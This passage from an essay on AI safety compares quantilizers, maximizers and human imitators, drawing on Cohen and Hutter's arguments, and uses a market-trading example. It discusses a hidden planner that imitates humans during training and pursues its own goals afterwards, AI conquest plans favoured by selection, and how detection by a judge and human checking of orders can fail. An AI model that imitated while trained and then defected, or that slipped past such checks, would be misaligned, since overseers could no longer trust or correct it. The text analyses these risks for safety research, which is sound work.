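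Another worry is that a hidden planner might imitate humans during training and pursue its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter expect training to gradually remove such a planner. While it waits, its only useful function is to approve the answer from the part of the network that actually predicts humans, and a fixed instruction to approve would work equally well. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

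One of the six comes from Christiano, who suggested it only as a possibility. An imitator might give weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will one day insert a well-timed mistake that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator gives far more weight to a simpler hypothesis, which leaves out the beings and draws the same data directly from the distribution they would have used.

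Selection doesn't create planners or distant beings, although it could multiply whatever small chance remains by up to 1/q. It does more damage to the replies to the other three arguments. (The applications to quantilizers that follow are new inferences; Cohen and Hutter discuss imitation without selection.)

The first of these three is the worry, also raised under *Just Imitate Humans?*, that optimal planning may be simpler to describe than human planning. Cohen and Hutter answer, much as Cohen did there, that the two can be told apart from the records. They add that it would be cumbersome to hypothesize that people behave in ordinary human ways in most situations and optimally in a few. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, an ideal imitator still gives such a hypothesis some weight, and selection can make the plans that the hypothesis predicts up to 1/q times as likely.

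The second argument, from the writer Gwern Branwen, is that an imitator might continue its own text as the story of an AI that conquers the world. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can describe such a conquest but can't write a plan that would work, so an imitation of the author can't either. This is reassuring about a typical story, but if U measures how well a plan would work, selection favors the rare plans that go beyond what the author could do. Jermyn's imagined authors raise the same problem.

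The third, which Yudkowsky put forward in 2023, is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of actions and a model of their effects, and that its output is only a list of steps until something carries them out. A quantilizer supplies much of what is missing. U sets a goal, the selection step compares plans by how well they serve it, and the system carries out the selected plan.

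Selection also weakens the argument's starting point, that a good imitator is hard to tell from a human. Suppose M copies the traders except for the 1 order in 500 that wrecks the market. A judge who sees a single order, equally likely to come from M or from a trader, can guess its source correctly 50.1% of the time. If orders from both sources are first selected at q = 1/100, and M's wrecking orders score highest, the judge can be right 60% of the time. Ten selected orders would usually be enough to identify M.

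The argument concerns extinction, and on that risk it supports a clear distinction between kinds of system. Imitation can still do other harm, since a perfect imitator would crash markets as often as people do. Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and to treat imitators separately. A quantilizer doesn't fit neatly into either class. One that discards the worst half of M's proposals is close to an imitator, while one that keeps the top billionth of M's year-long plans should probably count as a long-term planner.

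### Comparing systems that are equally capable

A quantilizer could be safer than a maximizer only because it achieves less. Jermyn raises a version of this objection, doubting that quantilizers would be competitive even if they had a safety advantage "at fixed power". A fair test would therefore weaken the maximizer until both systems made the same profit, then compare the harm each caused.

The firm could weaken the maximizer in many ways, such as capping the size of its orders or restricting it to a short list of approved trades. If only a very large order could crash the market, a maximizer with a size cap might earn as much as the quantilizer and do less harm. Taylor's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the designer knows nothing about where the hidden cost lies.

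Diplomacy allows a rough comparison of anchored and unanchored search at similar playing strength. With λ = 0.001, anchored search played at least as well as search without the penalty and predicted human moves better, so its closer match to human play didn't come from playing badly. But both searches used the same imitator, and neither game scores nor move prediction measures harm.

The comparison should also include a bigger imitator, which Jermyn expects to be a better use of the computing power. The commenter thought that, if safety were otherwise solved, designers might avoid the extra computation for each decision by training a student model on the filtered outputs. The student would need only one proposal per decision, but it would also learn the errors that the filter selected.

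### A guarantee that invites harder use

The assistant could be safer than an optimizer with no anchor and still be unacceptable. If 20% of its orders would each wreck the market, it would be five times safer than a maximizer whose every order would do so, but no regulator should license either.

People may also treat the maximizer and the quantilizer differently. Suppose a firm knows that its maximizer is dangerous, so it has traders check every order, and they stop 999 of every 1,000 wrecking orders. The maximizer then wrecks the market 1 time in 1,000. The firm lets its quantilizer trade unchecked because it believes the quantilizer has a proven ceiling of 1 in 1,000. But the proof used the traders' record, and the quantilizer samples from M, which proposes wrecking orders 1 time in 500. The real ceiling is 1 in 5, so the unchecked quantilizer could wreck the market 200 times as often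 as the checked maximizer, even though its design is safer.

This objection is about how people would behave, and the figures are only an illustration. A firm that understood the bound would check the quantilizer's orders too, and the quantilizer would keep its advantage if the checking were equally good. The risk comes from quoting the theorem without its assumption about the base distribution. A firm that trusts the ceiling may also lower q to earn more, and below q = 1/500 the quantilizer's ceiling is no better than the maximizer's.
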